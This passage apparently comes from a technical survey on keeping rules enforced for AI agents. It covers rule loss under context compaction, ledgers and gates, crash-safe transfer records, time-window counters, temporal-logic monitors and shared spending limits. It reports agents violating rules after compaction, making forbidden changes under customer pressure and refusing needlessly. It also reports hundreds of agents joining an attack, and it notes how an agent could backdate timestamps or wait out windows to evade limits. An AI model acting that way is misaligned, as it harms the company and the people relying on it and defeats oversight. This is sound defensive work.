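Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks to compare placing a rule in a protected system area with placing it in an early message of the ordinary history. He used 1,672 points from AutoGen at which an agent was about to respond, drawn from 90 customer-service tasks, and 324 points from OpenHands at which an agent was about to act, drawn from five software-repair conversations. After placing the rule, he shrank the space available. Pressure is the amount of other material divided by the space left for it, so the material doesn't fit when pressure is above 1.

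| How the framework shortens the context | Placement of the rule | Rule intact at pressure 0.5 | At pressure 1 | At pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | Ordinary history | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
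| OpenHands, rolling removal | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summaries | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |

OpenHands summaries weakened the rule but didn't remove it. Settings that never shortened the history also kept every rule, but only by exceeding the available space.

In a separate audit that used simulated agent set-ups, truncation and rolling summaries failed to preserve the rules in 7 of 10 cases with moderate overflow and in all 10 with severe overflow. The context-building methods already configured for those set-ups failed in 3 of 10 cases with moderate overflow and 4 of 10 with severe overflow. No method failed when everything fit in the context.

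Santos-Grueiro warns that he imposed the overflow. The highest pressure in the original recordings was 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands, so none came close to filling the context. He also chose to put the rule in the ordinary history and doesn't know how often real applications do this. The replay is good evidence for protecting rules, but it doesn't show how often a company's agents lose them.

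### When losing a rule changes what the agent does

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents misbehave after losing a rule. In 90 trials with five models, the agents proposed no unsafe actions. They completed the task safely in 60 trials, refused unnecessarily in 9 and gave malformed answers in 21.

The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 trials, so we can learn little from the others about the effect of losing it. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rule in every trial. Still, the agents always had access to an unsafe tool and never tried to use it, even in those 20 trials. A damaged context doesn't by itself lead to a harmful action, and this result deserves as much weight as the replay.

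The result differs sharply from those of the inbox test and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026). Chen gave seven models a rule, compacted the context and then made a request that broke the rule. No model broke it while the full context was available, but after compaction they broke it in 30 percent of cases. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not increase after compaction when the rule was in a protected system message.

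The difference is probably due partly to the kind of rule. In Chen's tests, violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms rose by only 6. A model can refuse to disable security logging without any instruction, but it can't know a company's spending limit unless it is given one. The hints in Santos-Grueiro's tool descriptions may also have helped. The directness of Chen's requests for the forbidden action can't be the whole explanation, because the message in the inbox test was only an instruction to continue.

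For a company that relies on written instructions, protected placement is therefore a sensible minimum. The software should also check that all the applicable rules fit before it calls the model. Santos-Grueiro tested sets of rules that could be too long for the space reserved for them. A system that repeated the applicable rules without checking proceeded with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases. With the check, it stopped in all 25. A model can still fail to follow a rule in its context, so he also recommends a monitor that checks each action against the rules.

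### LedgerAgent's record of what tools returned

The model may also need the facts behind a rule to plan properly. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps these facts in a ledger, a structured store outside the conversation. When the agent successfully reads an order or a reservation, ordinary code saves the result under a fixed name such as `orders.1234`. The software adds the whole ledger to the context before each model call, so the model doesn't have to search old messages for these facts.

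A gate checks any call that changes something, such as a refund or cancellation, against the ledger before the call runs. For example, a retail rule allows a return only if the order has been delivered. The gate can let the call through, send it back with an explanation of the broken rule, or refuse it. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 such checks for airline, retail and telecom tasks. In a fourth domain, telehealth, they used the ledger without a gate.

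The measure of success was pass^*k*, the share of tasks the agent completes in all of *k* independent attempts. Across the four domains, LedgerAgent raised average pass^1 by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points for three models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5) and pass^4 by 5.6 to 8.3 points. In the airline and retail domains, pass^1 rose by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 for GPT-5.2. The ledger made each prompt longer but didn't change the number of model calls.

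The larger gains in pass^4 suggest that the ledger makes agents more consistent. But these scores count completed tasks, so they don't show how many forbidden actions the gate stopped. Agents still sometimes made forbidden flight changes after a customer pushed back. The dialogues were also too short to test compaction, though the design should handle it because the ledger doesn't depend on old messages.

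LedgerAgent stores what the agent has observed, not what it has done. The ledger leaves out the results of calls that change a record, so the agent must read the record again to see its new state. This helps keep the ledger accurate, but R2 would work only if the agent read the bank's list of transfers after each payment. The gate also doesn't treat missing information as a violation unless a rule requires that information, so a spending cap without such a requirement would not count a transfer the agent hadn't read. An enforcement point for R2 should record every transfer itself.

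### agentfootprint's use of the conversation

agentfootprint, a programming library for building agents, takes the opposite approach. footprintjs' *Sequence governance (recipe)* explains that the library works out the sequence of past tool calls from the conversation history whenever a rule needs it. One sample rule stops the agent after three refunds. Another stops it from sending a chat message straight after running Python code, a combination that could leak data.

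The guide rightly advises developers not to keep a separate copy of the sequence, because one reliable source is better than two that might differ. If an agent fails and resumes from a checkpoint, the resumed run has the same conversation and therefore the same sequence, but a counter in the failed program's memory would restart at zero.

This works only if the restored conversation contains every completed call in its original form. If an application compacts the conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, earlier refunds disappear from the sequence and the agent can make three more. The guide doesn't mention compaction. A developer could keep the complete conversation for the rules and send only a shortened copy to the model. The complete copy would then be a full log, and would need to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

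Even a complete conversation can miss one action. agentfootprint doesn't count a call until its result is in the conversation. If the program crashes after a refund but before the result arrives, the resumed run has the same sequence as before the refund.

### A recovery procedure

The standard way databases protect against crashes is write-ahead logging, which *LogAct* (2026) describes as writing a description of each transaction to a log before changing any data. Some workflow systems recover by replaying recorded results through a fixed series of steps. An agent has no fixed series because the model chooses each step as it goes, and many of its actions have no predefined way to undo them. An enforcement point should therefore save its record directly rather than rely on rerunning the agent to reconstruct it.

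1. When a task starts, create its record, even though it is empty, under a task identifier that the agent can't change.
2. Before an action runs, save an entry with the action's own ID, its details and the status "in flight".
3. When the result arrives, change the status to "completed" or "failed".
4. After a crash, load the record by its task identifier before the agent continues.
5. For each entry still in flight, ask the system that received the action what happened.
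6. If the record doesn't load, refuse any action whose rules depend on it.

The task identifier must stay the same when the task resumes, but a session ID may change. The record should also name the user, so the enforcement point can find totals that cover several tasks. Step 1 distinguishes a new task, which has an empty record, from an old task whose record is missing. Without step 6, the enforcement point might treat a missing record as an empty history, and R1 and R2 would then allow actions they should block.

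As in AgentCore, where a cap should sum requests instead of responses, payroll reads and transfers should count from step 2. Approvals should count only from step 3. A crash between the two steps can then block a legitimate action but can't allow a forbidden one. (A later section covers keeping several enforcement points synchronized.)

### A crash in the middle of a transfer

A week after the earlier example, Ana's agent has already transferred $3,000 in the last 24 hours. R2 allows $10,000.

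- At 11:00, the software saves a copy of the agent's context.
- At 11:01, the agent proposes a $5,000 transfer. The total would be $8,000, so the enforcement point allows it, saves an in-flight entry and sends the request to the bank with the action's ID.
- At 11:02, the bank makes the payment, but the company's server crashes before the confirmation arrives.
- At 11:10, the agent restarts from the 11:00 context, which has no trace of the transfer.

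If R2's history came from the context, R2 would again add $5,000 to $3,000 and allow the transfer. The supplier would receive $5,000 twice, and $13,000 in total would leave the account. With the procedure above, the enforcement point loads the in-flight entry and queries the bank about it before the agent continues.

| Answer from the bank | New status | Total under R2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
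| The payment went through | Completed | $8,000 | The software tells the agent, which moves on |
| The bank didn't pay and has canceled the request | Failed | $3,000 | The agent may try again |
| No clear answer | Still in flight | $8,000 | A person investigates, and the agent may not repeat the transfer |

The software has to tell the agent about the payment because R2 alone won't always stop a duplicate. For example, if the interrupted transfer had been for $1,000, sending it twice would have brought the total to only $5,000. In the second row, the bank must cancel the request because the request might otherwise arrive late and add to the new payment.

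The action's ID offers further protection if the bank supports idempotency, meaning it carries out requests with the same ID only once. But the restarted model might propose the transfer as if it were new, and the software might give it a new ID, so the enforcement point should contact the bank before the model proposes anything.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a similar procedure by causing crashes and repeating requests. The full system repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler systems repeated 117. Xu then switched off only the step that checks the receiving system to see whether an action took place. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. In Ana's case, the supplier would receive only one payment, but the agent couldn't continue because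 nobody would know whether the payment had gone through.

The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu introduced faults into the step that saves evidence of an action, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the system doesn't mark an action as complete without that evidence. He ran all the tests with 24 constructed cases on single machines, using a test database instead of a real bank. He also reused recorded model responses, so the tests don't show what happens when a restarted model words its request differently. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

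## Time windows, decay and forgetting

If an enforcement record survives every crash and compaction, old events in it can keep blocking or allowing actions for years. How long an event should count depends on what the rule uses it for.

R2 itself stops counting a transfer after 24 hours, because the company wants to limit how much money leaves in a day.

Under R3, an approval should expire early. Ana approves an email based on what she knows at that moment, and the longer the agent waits, the more may have changed. An approval that expires too soon only makes R3 stricter, since the agent has to ask her again. AWS's sample rule allows an hour between approving and selling shares, which may be too long when prices are moving quickly, but a supplier's address rarely changes in an hour.

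Under R1, letting events expire is dangerous because losing an event makes the rule looser. Untrusted text doesn't become safer with age. The agent can follow it as long as it remains in context or memory, so the taint should last as long as the agent can read the text or anything derived from it.

### Four ways to count over time

A **fixed window** starts a new count at set times, such as midnight. The enforcement point stores only a running total and the date. If a rule allows *N* actions a day, an agent can take *N* at 23:59 and another *N* at 00:01, or 2*N* in two minutes. It can't exceed 2*N* in any 24 hours, because a 24-hour period overlaps at most two windows. Fixed windows are easy to understand because the allowance renews at a known time. Dogwood, the language of AgentCore's temporal policies, doesn't have them yet, but InfoQ reports that windows tied to clock times are on its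 roadmap.

A **sliding window** of length *d* counts everything between *d* ago and now. No period of length *d* can contain more than *N* actions, because the check on the last action in that period covers all the others. The drawback is storage, because the enforcement point has to keep the time and amount of every event in the window, and R2 doesn't limit the number of transfers. An agent that sends $10,000 one dollar at a time creates 10,000 entries.

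*Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) divides the window into short intervals and stores one summary for each. If the monitor produces results at a fixed rate, the memory it needs can be calculated in advance. An enforcement point has to answer whenever a request arrives, so its intervals won't line up exactly with the window. For R2, it could keep 25 hourly totals, one for the current hour and one for each of the 24 before it. The oldest total may include transfers that are up to an hour too old, so the rule can be slightly too strict but never too lax.

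A **token bucket** holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each action uses tokens, and the enforcement point blocks any action that needs more than the bucket holds. The enforcement point stores only the number of tokens and the time of the last update. Over a period *T*, the agent starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rT*, so it can spend at most *b* + *rT*. With a capacity of $10,000 and a refill rate of $10,000 a day, an agent can send $20,000 in 24 hours. To guarantee R2's limit, the capacity and the daily refill must add up to at most $10,000. If each is $5,000, the agent can never make a transfer larger than $5,000.

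A **decaying counter** gives old events less weight instead of dropping them all at once. At each action, the enforcement point updates the count *c*:

*c* := *c* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *x*.

Here *t* is the time since the last update, *h* is the half-life and *x* is the size of the new action. The enforcement point blocks the action if *c* would exceed the limit *L*. It stores two numbers, the count and the time of the last update.

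Between actions, the count falls at a rate of *c* × ln 2 / *h*. An agent that keeps the count at *L* can add only as much as decays, so its sustained rate is

*L* × ln 2 / *h*.

With a limit of $10,000 and a half-life of 24 hours, an agent can spend close to $6,930 a day over the long run, but only by making many small transfers. If it makes one transfer a day, the count decays from $10,000 to $5,000 between transfers, which leaves room for only $5,000. The agent can also spend more than $10,000 in a single day. Starting from a count of zero, it could send $10,000 at once and about $6,930 more over the next 24 hours.

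The table applies all four methods to R2. The token bucket's capacity and daily refill are both $10,000. The last column shows the verdict on Ana's $7,000 transfer, which comes 19 hours after the $4,000 one, assuming the rule counts both transfers.

| Method | What it stores | Most in any 24 hours | Most per day in the long run | Ana's $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, reset at midnight | A total and a date | $20,000 | $10,000 | Allowed |
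| Sliding window, 24 hours | Every transfer in the window | $10,000 | $10,000 | Blocked |
| Token bucket | Two numbers | $20,000 | $10,000 | Allowed |
| Decaying counter, 24-hour half-life | Two numbers | About $16,930 | About $6,930 | Allowed |

By Tuesday morning, the token bucket is full again, and the decaying counter has fallen from $4,000 to about $2,310. At these settings, only the sliding window enforces R2 as written. The others smooth out bursts well, but a company that uses them for a strict cap has to choose lower settings.

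### Evaluating "approved within the past hour"

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks logs against rules written in metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means the rules can include time limits, and "first-order" means they can refer to particular users, recipients and amounts. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's operators are built on a subset of this logic. *Maris* (2025), a system for enforcing privacy policies on groups of cooperating agents, runs MonPoly.

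The logic's main operator for the past is "since". The log is a series of time points, and τ*ᵢ* is the timestamp of point *i*. The formula φ S*_I* ψ ("φ since ψ, within the interval *I*") is true at point *i* if there is a point *j* ≤ *i* such that:

- ψ is true at *j*
- τ*ᵢ* − τ*ⱼ* is in *I*
- φ is true at every point after *j*, up to and including *i*

"Approved within the past hour" is the special case where φ is always true, ψ is the approval, and *I* runs from zero to one hour.

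To evaluate such a formula, the monitor doesn't have to search the whole log each time. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, keep a list of earlier results with their timestamps. At each new time point, the monitor does the following:

1. It deletes entries that are too old for the interval.
2. It removes from the remaining entries anything for which φ is now false.
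3. It adds an entry for anything that makes ψ true now.
4. It combines all the entries whose age is within the interval.

Suppose a version of R3 allows an external email only if Ana approved an email to the same supplier less than an hour ago.

| Time | Event | List afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ana approves an email to supplier A | (09:00, A) | |
| 09:30 | Ana approves an email to supplier B | (09:00, A), (09:30, B) | |
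| 09:50 | The agent tries to email A | (09:00, A), (09:30, B) | Allowed |
| 10:10 | The agent tries to email A again | (09:30, B) | Blocked |
| 10:20 | The agent tries to email B | (09:30, B) | Allowed |

The company can make each approval valid for only one email by setting φ to "no email to this supplier has been completed". Step 2 would then remove A from the list once the 09:50 email had gone out.

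MonPoly reports violations, but an enforcement point has to prevent them, so the enforcement point evaluates the rule before the action takes effect, as if the action had already happened. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, examines which rules a program can enforce by suppressing some actions and causing others.

### How much a monitor has to store

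A time limit reduces storage because events outside the interval can't affect the verdict. But as *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) explains, storage has a fixed bound only if the number of events in a given time is also bounded. If an agent makes a million transfers in a day, a 24-hour window contains a million events. In the worst case, MonPoly's storage grows with the log.

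Many rules need to store much less. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), a case study of the Android operating system, describes a monitor that evaluates "since within *n*" from its previous verdict and one stored number, in effect the age of the latest qualifying event. It doesn't need the ages of earlier events, because if the latest approval is too old, so are all the earlier ones. R3 would need one such number for each supplier.

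This shortcut fails if an event can also be too recent. *Maris* allows rules such as "between *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds ago", which a company could use to impose a waiting period. If an approval counts only when it is 10 to 60 minutes old, then at 09:35 the 09:30 approval is still too recent but one from 09:00 would count, so the monitor has to keep both.

A rule without a time limit can need the least storage. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), an operator without time bounds needs only a constant amount of storage, while one with time bounds may need to store a set of intervals that varies in size. Without a time limit, R1 needs only its two marks. A 24-hour limit would require storing times as well, so saving space is no reason to let R1's events expire.

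Totals require the most care. The rule in MonPoly's main example forbids users from withdrawing more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice breaks it by withdrawing $6,000 on day 10 and $6,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which doesn't break it because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. If they had been exactly 30 days apart, the result would depend on whether the 30-day window includes its endpoint. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu exclude the endpoint in their formula but include it in the file they give to the program.

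A rule that adds up past amounts can also undercount them by treating identical events as one. The logic works with sets, and a set can't contain the same item twice. In an example by Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at one time and another 3 later, but the sum is 12 instead of 15. Attaching a time or position to each withdrawal fixes this because no two are then identical. HKU SPACE's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a copy of an AWS post, includes a Dogwood rule that does this to cap transfers at $50,000 over 12 hours. Without the time or position, an agent that repeatedly sent the same amount could exceed the cap.

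Every time limit also depends on an accurate clock. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's repository tells developers to make sure timestamps are trustworthy. If an agent could set its own timestamps, it could backdate a transfer by two days so that R2 would never count it.

### Keeping events without their order

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it remembers which events it has allowed, but not their order or how many times each occurred. He called this set of events a shallow history. If the history is *H* and the monitor allows event *a*, the new history is *H* ∪ {*a*}.

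Several well-known rules survive this reduction:

- **"No *b* after *a*."** The monitor only has to know whether *a* is in the set.
- **The Chinese Wall policy.** A consultant who has seen one company's confidential data can't see a competitor's.
- **The low-water-mark policy.** A program's trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and it can't write to anything with a higher level.
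- **One-out-of-*k* authorization.** A program's first actions show whether it is, for example, a browser or an editor, and from then on it has only the rights of that type.
- **Assured pipelines without loops.** Data goes through processing steps in a fixed order, and no step happens twice.

R1 also still works, since it depends only on whether two kinds of event are in the history. R3 still works as originally worded. R2 doesn't, because two transfers of $4,000 would become one.

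Fong proved that a monitor with only a shallow history, which records the set of past actions but not their order, can't enforce some rules that depend on order. His example allows the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, and their beginnings, but nothing else. After *ab* or *ba*, the set is {*a*, *b*}, so the monitor can't tell whether *c* or *d* should come next. An important example for agents is FORGE's rule that a coding agent must scan its latest edit before publishing. The set is {edit, scan} whether the agent scanned before or after the edit.

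Deliberate forgetting can solve this problem. Fong also studied monitors that delete chosen events from the set when another event occurs. If every edit deletes the earlier scan, a scan stays in the set only if the agent hasn't edited the code since. Similarly, each completed email could delete the approval it used. These monitors can enforce some rules that a plain shallow history can't, but Fong proved that they can't enforce every rule that a monitor with the full history can.

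Deleting a scan after an edit makes more sense than letting it expire after an hour, because a scan stays valid until the code changes, however long that takes.

### The case for forgetting and the case for a long memory

Without forgetting, restrictions accumulate. If R1 counted everything ever done for Ana, her agent would permanently lose external email after its first web page and first payroll query. Fernandez's engine, which kept refusing an audit after an attack had ended, would refuse it forever if denials didn't expire. A long record also reveals a great deal about someone's work to their employer and to anyone who steals the record. A later section covers legal limits on storage. Saving storage is a weaker reason to forget, at least for checks after the fact. Basin and colleagues report using MonPoly on two years of Google logs, which contained over 26 billion events and took up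 0.4 terabytes.

The argument for a long memory is that someone who knows the window can wait until earlier actions no longer count. Under R2, an agent can send $10,000 every day, or $300,000 in 30 days, without breaking the rule. The company can add another limit over a longer period, such as $50,000 in 30 days. To enforce that limit, it needs only 31 daily totals and no record of what each payment was for.

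Waiting is even more useful against R1, because an agent that has kept the payroll data loses nothing by sending it later. The same delay can happen without anyone planning it. In NeuroTaint's example, an agent saved a confidential forecast on day 1 and put it in a report on day 4. With a 24-hour window, the longest AgentCore allows, the original read would have stopped counting on day 2, so a rule against putting confidential figures in such reports would not have been triggered on day 4. A seven-day window would have caught this report, but not the same report on day 9.

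A decaying score has the same flaw. Suppose reading a confidential document sets a score to 1, the score halves every day, and the rule blocks reports while the score is above 0.2. The score falls to 0.2 after about 2.3 days, so the rule is equivalent to a 2.3-day window.

A label stored with the forecast, as in NeuroTaint, avoids this. The label lasts until someone deletes the forecast and everything derived from it, or decides the forecast is no longer confidential, for instance because the company has published its results. Meanwhile, the company can delete the record of who read the document and when, as long as no other rule needs it. This answers much of the privacy objection to a long memory, although the label may reveal something about the source. Storing labels this way doesn't stop restrictions from piling up as the labels spread from note to note.

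### Measuring the gap between related actions

The best evidence for choosing a window's length would be the time between related actions in real deployments. For example, a company could measure how long agents take to use an approval. If agents sent 95 percent of approved emails within ten minutes, a one-hour limit would be longer than necessary for most of them. The company could shorten the limit and see how many more approval requests people had to answer.

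An organization that sets time windows for prohibitions and totals should measure how long confirmed incidents lasted, for example from the first time an agent read payroll data to the leak, or from the first fraudulent transfer to the last. The longest incidents matter more than the typical ones, because a window long enough for 95 percent of incidents still misses one in 20. The organization should measure each kind of agent separately, because a personal assistant may return to a note after months, while an agent that processes invoices may finish each one in minutes.

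Such measurements would tend to understate the gaps. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't connect a leak to a payroll read 60 days earlier. Detectors that examine only short histories also find mostly quick attacks, so slow ones may never appear among the confirmed incidents. Attackers who learn the length of a window can also wait until it has passed. Measured gaps therefore give only a minimum duration for restrictions, though they can give a fairly reliable expiry time for approvals, because honest agents seldom have a reason to delay.

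## Limits shared by many agent instances and what they cost to enforce

A payment counts toward a limit only if the enforcement point that checks the next payment has a record of it. This is easy when one enforcement point handles every action. But a company with many instances may have many enforcement points, often in different data centers, and each one at first has records only of the actions it allowed.

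Suppose Ana's employer runs 50 instances of a payment agent, each behind its own enforcement point, and wants the whole deployment to transfer at most $10,000 a day. If each point enforced its own $10,000 limit, the deployment could transfer $500,000 a day. In Fernandez's test, each agent got its own two approvals. Fernandez finds it reassuring that approvals grew no faster than the number of agents, but that growth is a problem when all the agents pay from one bank account. To enforce a single limit, the enforcement points need shared state, meaning a record of the total that all of them can read and change.

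METR, an organization that tests AI models, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026 and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The incident shows the need to monitor agents as a group, but it didn't test any shared counter.

### How much old copies can overspend

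One simple way to share a total is to give each point a copy and update the copies from time to time. If every copy shows that the deployment has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit, each point will allow another $1,000. If all 50 points do so before the next update, they will allow another $50,000, for a total of $59,000, even though each point applied the limit correctly to the figure it had.

In general, let *L* be the limit, *n* the number of points and *s* the amount that every copy shows. If *s* was correct at the last update, the total before the next one can reach

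*s* + *n*(*L* − *s*),

which exceeds the limit by (*n* − 1)(*L* − *s*). Here that is 49 × $1,000, or $49,000. The possible overspend is largest at the start of the day, when *s* is zero, so it isn't enough to update the copies more often once the budget is nearly gone.

Frequent updates help if the company also limits how fast each point can spend. Suppose each point can send at most *r* dollars a minute, and every payment appears in all the copies within *D* minutes. A point's copy can then be missing at most (*n* − 1)*rD* of the other points' payments, so the total can't exceed the limit by more than that. If *r* is $100 and *D* is half a minute, the deployment can overspend by at most $2,450. The company could set the limit in the copies to $7,550 and stay within $10,000. This works only while updates arrive on time, so a point must stop paying when its copy is more than half a minute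 old.

### Four ways to share a limit

| Design | Delay for each action | Possible overspend | Budget that may sit unused | During a network failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central counter | A round trip to the counter | None | None | Points that can't reach the counter must stop |
| A fixed share for each point | None | None | Whatever each point doesn't need | Each point can use up its own share |
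| Escrow, where points reserve part of the budget and can pass it on | Usually very little, but a round trip when a point needs more | None | Money that idle or unreachable points hold | Each point can spend what it holds but can't get more |
| Approximate counts, which points exchange at intervals | None | Depends on how old the counts are | Some, when the estimates are too high | Up to *n* times the limit, unless points fall back on fixed shares |

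### One central counter

With a central counter, an enforcement point handles a payment in three steps:

1. It sends the amount to the counter.
2. The counter checks that the new total would be within the limit and adds the amount.
3. The counter replies, and the enforcement point allows or blocks the payment.

The counter must check and add in a single operation, because otherwise two payments could both pass the check before either changes the total. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) measured this problem in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, using databases in three Amazon data centers in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. In one version, each data center had its own copy of a counter, and clients read the counter, checked it and subtracted from it in separate steps. Only this version broke its limit, and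 it did so by more as the number of clients grew.

Another version kept the counter in the eastern United States. A round trip took about 80 milliseconds from the western United States and 96 from Europe. The database also rejected a change if another client had changed the counter in the meantime, so half of all operations failed with 100 clients and 90 percent with 200. A counter that queues requests avoids most of these failures.

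To test the effect of a slow store, Fernandez added a delay of 5 milliseconds to it, and his engine's throughput fell from 920,000 to 470 decisions a second. That is still about 40 million decisions a day, far more than most companies' payment agents would need. Another tenth of a second also makes little difference to an agent that waits several seconds for each model response.

Torre, Chang and Wang write in *Distributed Rate Limiter* that spreading a limiter over several sites is useful when a central one is infeasible or too slow. Neither condition is likely to hold for one company's payments, so a central counter is a sensible default. Its main weakness is that a single failure can stop every payment. A company could allow payments during an outage, but it would have no shared limit until the counter was working again.

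### Fixed shares

The company could instead give each of the 50 points a $200 share of the $10,000. The points then never have to communicate, and the total can't exceed $10,000. But no point could make Ana's $4,000 transfer, even on a day when the other 49 had nothing to pay.

Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, describe a provider with ten hosting centers that wants to carry at most 100 megabits per second for one service. If every center enforces the full limit, the total can reach 1,000 megabits per second. If each center gets 10, the service can use its full allowance only when traffic is evenly spread. They also tested ten web servers with a shared limit of 5 megabits per second. When all the demand moved to four servers, equal fixed shares would have limited those four to a total of 2 megabits per second.

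Fixed shares also depend on a fixed number of instances. If the company starts ten more and its software gives each one the usual $200, the total they can all spend rises to $12,000, even though no one changed the rule.

### Reserving money for an action in progress

Some payments take hours because the final price is still unknown or a manager still has to confirm. As with AgentCore's caps, the counter must include a payment before it is complete. But if the counter locks the whole budget until then, all the other agents have to wait.

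O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, solved this problem for databases. In one of his examples, a clerk needs to hold some stock while a customer decides whether to buy it. The clerk's transaction reserves a quantity and leaves the rest available to others. If the customer buys, the transaction commits, and the database subtracts the quantity used and releases any reserved stock left over. If the customer declines, the transaction aborts and the database releases all the reserved stock.

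While reservations are open, nobody knows how much will be left, so the database keeps the lowest and highest possible amounts. A new reservation has to fit within the lowest. For the company's $10,000 budget, a day might go like this:

| Event | Lowest possible remainder | Highest possible remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The day starts | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent A reserves $4,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
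| Agent B asks for $7,000, and the counter refuses | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent B reserves $5,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent A pays $3,200 and releases $800 | $1,800 | $6,800 |
| Agent B's payment fails, and B releases $5,000 | $6,800 | $6,800 |

The counter refuses the $7,000 because only $6,000 will remain if A spends its whole reservation. If the company subtracts refunds from total spending, an expected refund immediately raises the highest amount that could remain, but it raises the lowest only when the money arrives. This prevents agents from spending refunds that never come.

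O'Neil's method refuses a request immediately instead of making it wait. Suppose two agents each reserve $5,000 and then need another $1,000. If each waits for the other to release money, neither can continue. O'Neil points out that detecting such deadlocks can take an impractical amount of computation. The counter can still report whether the money might become available later, which helps the agent decide whether to try again.

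A reservation, like the in-flight entries described earlier, must survive a crash. O'Neil's design lets a program ask the database to save a reservation to disk before reporting success. If the connection then fails, only the reserved sum is unavailable, and other agents can keep using the rest of the budget.

### Passing spending rights between sites

Balegas and colleagues extended escrow to several sites. In their bounded counter, each site holds rights to spend part of the budget and can transfer unused rights to another site. The rights that a site holds are

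rights created there + rights received − rights given away − rights spent.

Suppose site A starts the day with $10,000 in rights and gives $3,000 each to B and C. Site A then spends $2,500 and B spends $500. They hold:

- A: $10,000 − $6,000 − $2,500 = $1,500
- B: $3,000 − $500 = $2,500
- C: $3,000

The total is $7,000, exactly what remains of the budget.

This works even when the sites have old information about each other. Only site A can spend A's rights or give them away, so A's record always includes everything that reduces them. The record may not yet include rights that another site has sent, so A's total can be too low but never too high. Each site must process its payments one at a time so that two payments can't use the same rights.

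A site that is running low on rights requests more in the background from a better-supplied site. It requests half the difference between their rights, so the other site never gives up more than half of what it has. If a message gets lost and the site repeats the request, the other site might send the rights twice. To prevent this, each request includes the total rights received from the other site so far, and the other site ignores the request if it has already sent more.

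In the tests, the faster of two bounded-counter designs added about 2 milliseconds to each operation and never exceeded the limit. A few operations took much longer because a site had to get rights from another site, most often when the budget was almost gone. Once the sites had used all the rights, they refused further operations without contacting each other.

These operations were far more uniform than a company's payments. In the example above, a $5,000 payment fits within the remaining $7,000, but no single site has enough rights for it, so one site must first collect more from the others. A company could reduce such delays by giving each of its 50 points $50 for small payments and keeping the other $7,500 at a central counter for larger ones.

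Escrow also works with a sliding 24-hour window. Each site can restore its own spending rights 24 hours after using them, without contacting the others, and the total spent in any 24 hours still can't exceed $10,000.

### When a site holding money disappears

If a network failure separates the sites, each can keep using up the rights it holds. The rest of the deployment can't use an unreachable site's rights until the connection returns.

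Balegas and colleagues say that if a site fails permanently, the others can recover its rights, because every full copy of the counter records who owned them. With payments, however, the lost site may have spent some of its rights after it last sent an update, so the other sites could spend the same money again. The company should check the bank's record of payments before recovering the rights.

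Leases, which are reservations that expire at a set time unless the holder renews them, deal with part of this problem. When a point's lease on $200 expires, the point must stop spending, but the central counter has no record of how much of the $200 it has used. The counter should treat the full $200 as spent until the point reconnects or the bank supplies the figures. For request rates, the counter can issue a new lease, because requests from a few minutes ago no longer matter.

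### Approximate counts

Raghavan and colleagues designed limiters for network traffic, where a slight excess does little harm. In one design, called global random drop, each limiter repeats these steps:

1. It measures the traffic arriving over a short interval, such as 50 milliseconds.
2. It sends its figures to a few other limiters, chosen at random.
3. It combines the figures it has received to estimate total demand.
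4. If demand exceeds the limit, it drops each packet with probability (demand − limit)/demand.

If demand is 12.5 megabits per second and the limit is 10, each limiter drops 20 percent of its packets, so about 10 megabits per second get through. No limiter has to contact another before forwarding a packet.

In another design, flow proportional share, each limiter has its own token bucket and adjusts the refill rate according to its share of the active connections. The number of connections changes more slowly than the amount of traffic, so outdated information causes smaller errors.

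In a test with 5,000 connections and two limiters sharing a limit of 50 megabits per second, global random drop let through 53 megabits per second and flow proportional share let through 46. A single central limiter let through 51. In a larger test, global random drop failed to hold the limit with more than 50 limiters because it needed fresher estimates. Flow proportional share held the limit with up to 490 limiters, and the messages between them used bandwidth equal to less than 3 percent of the limit.

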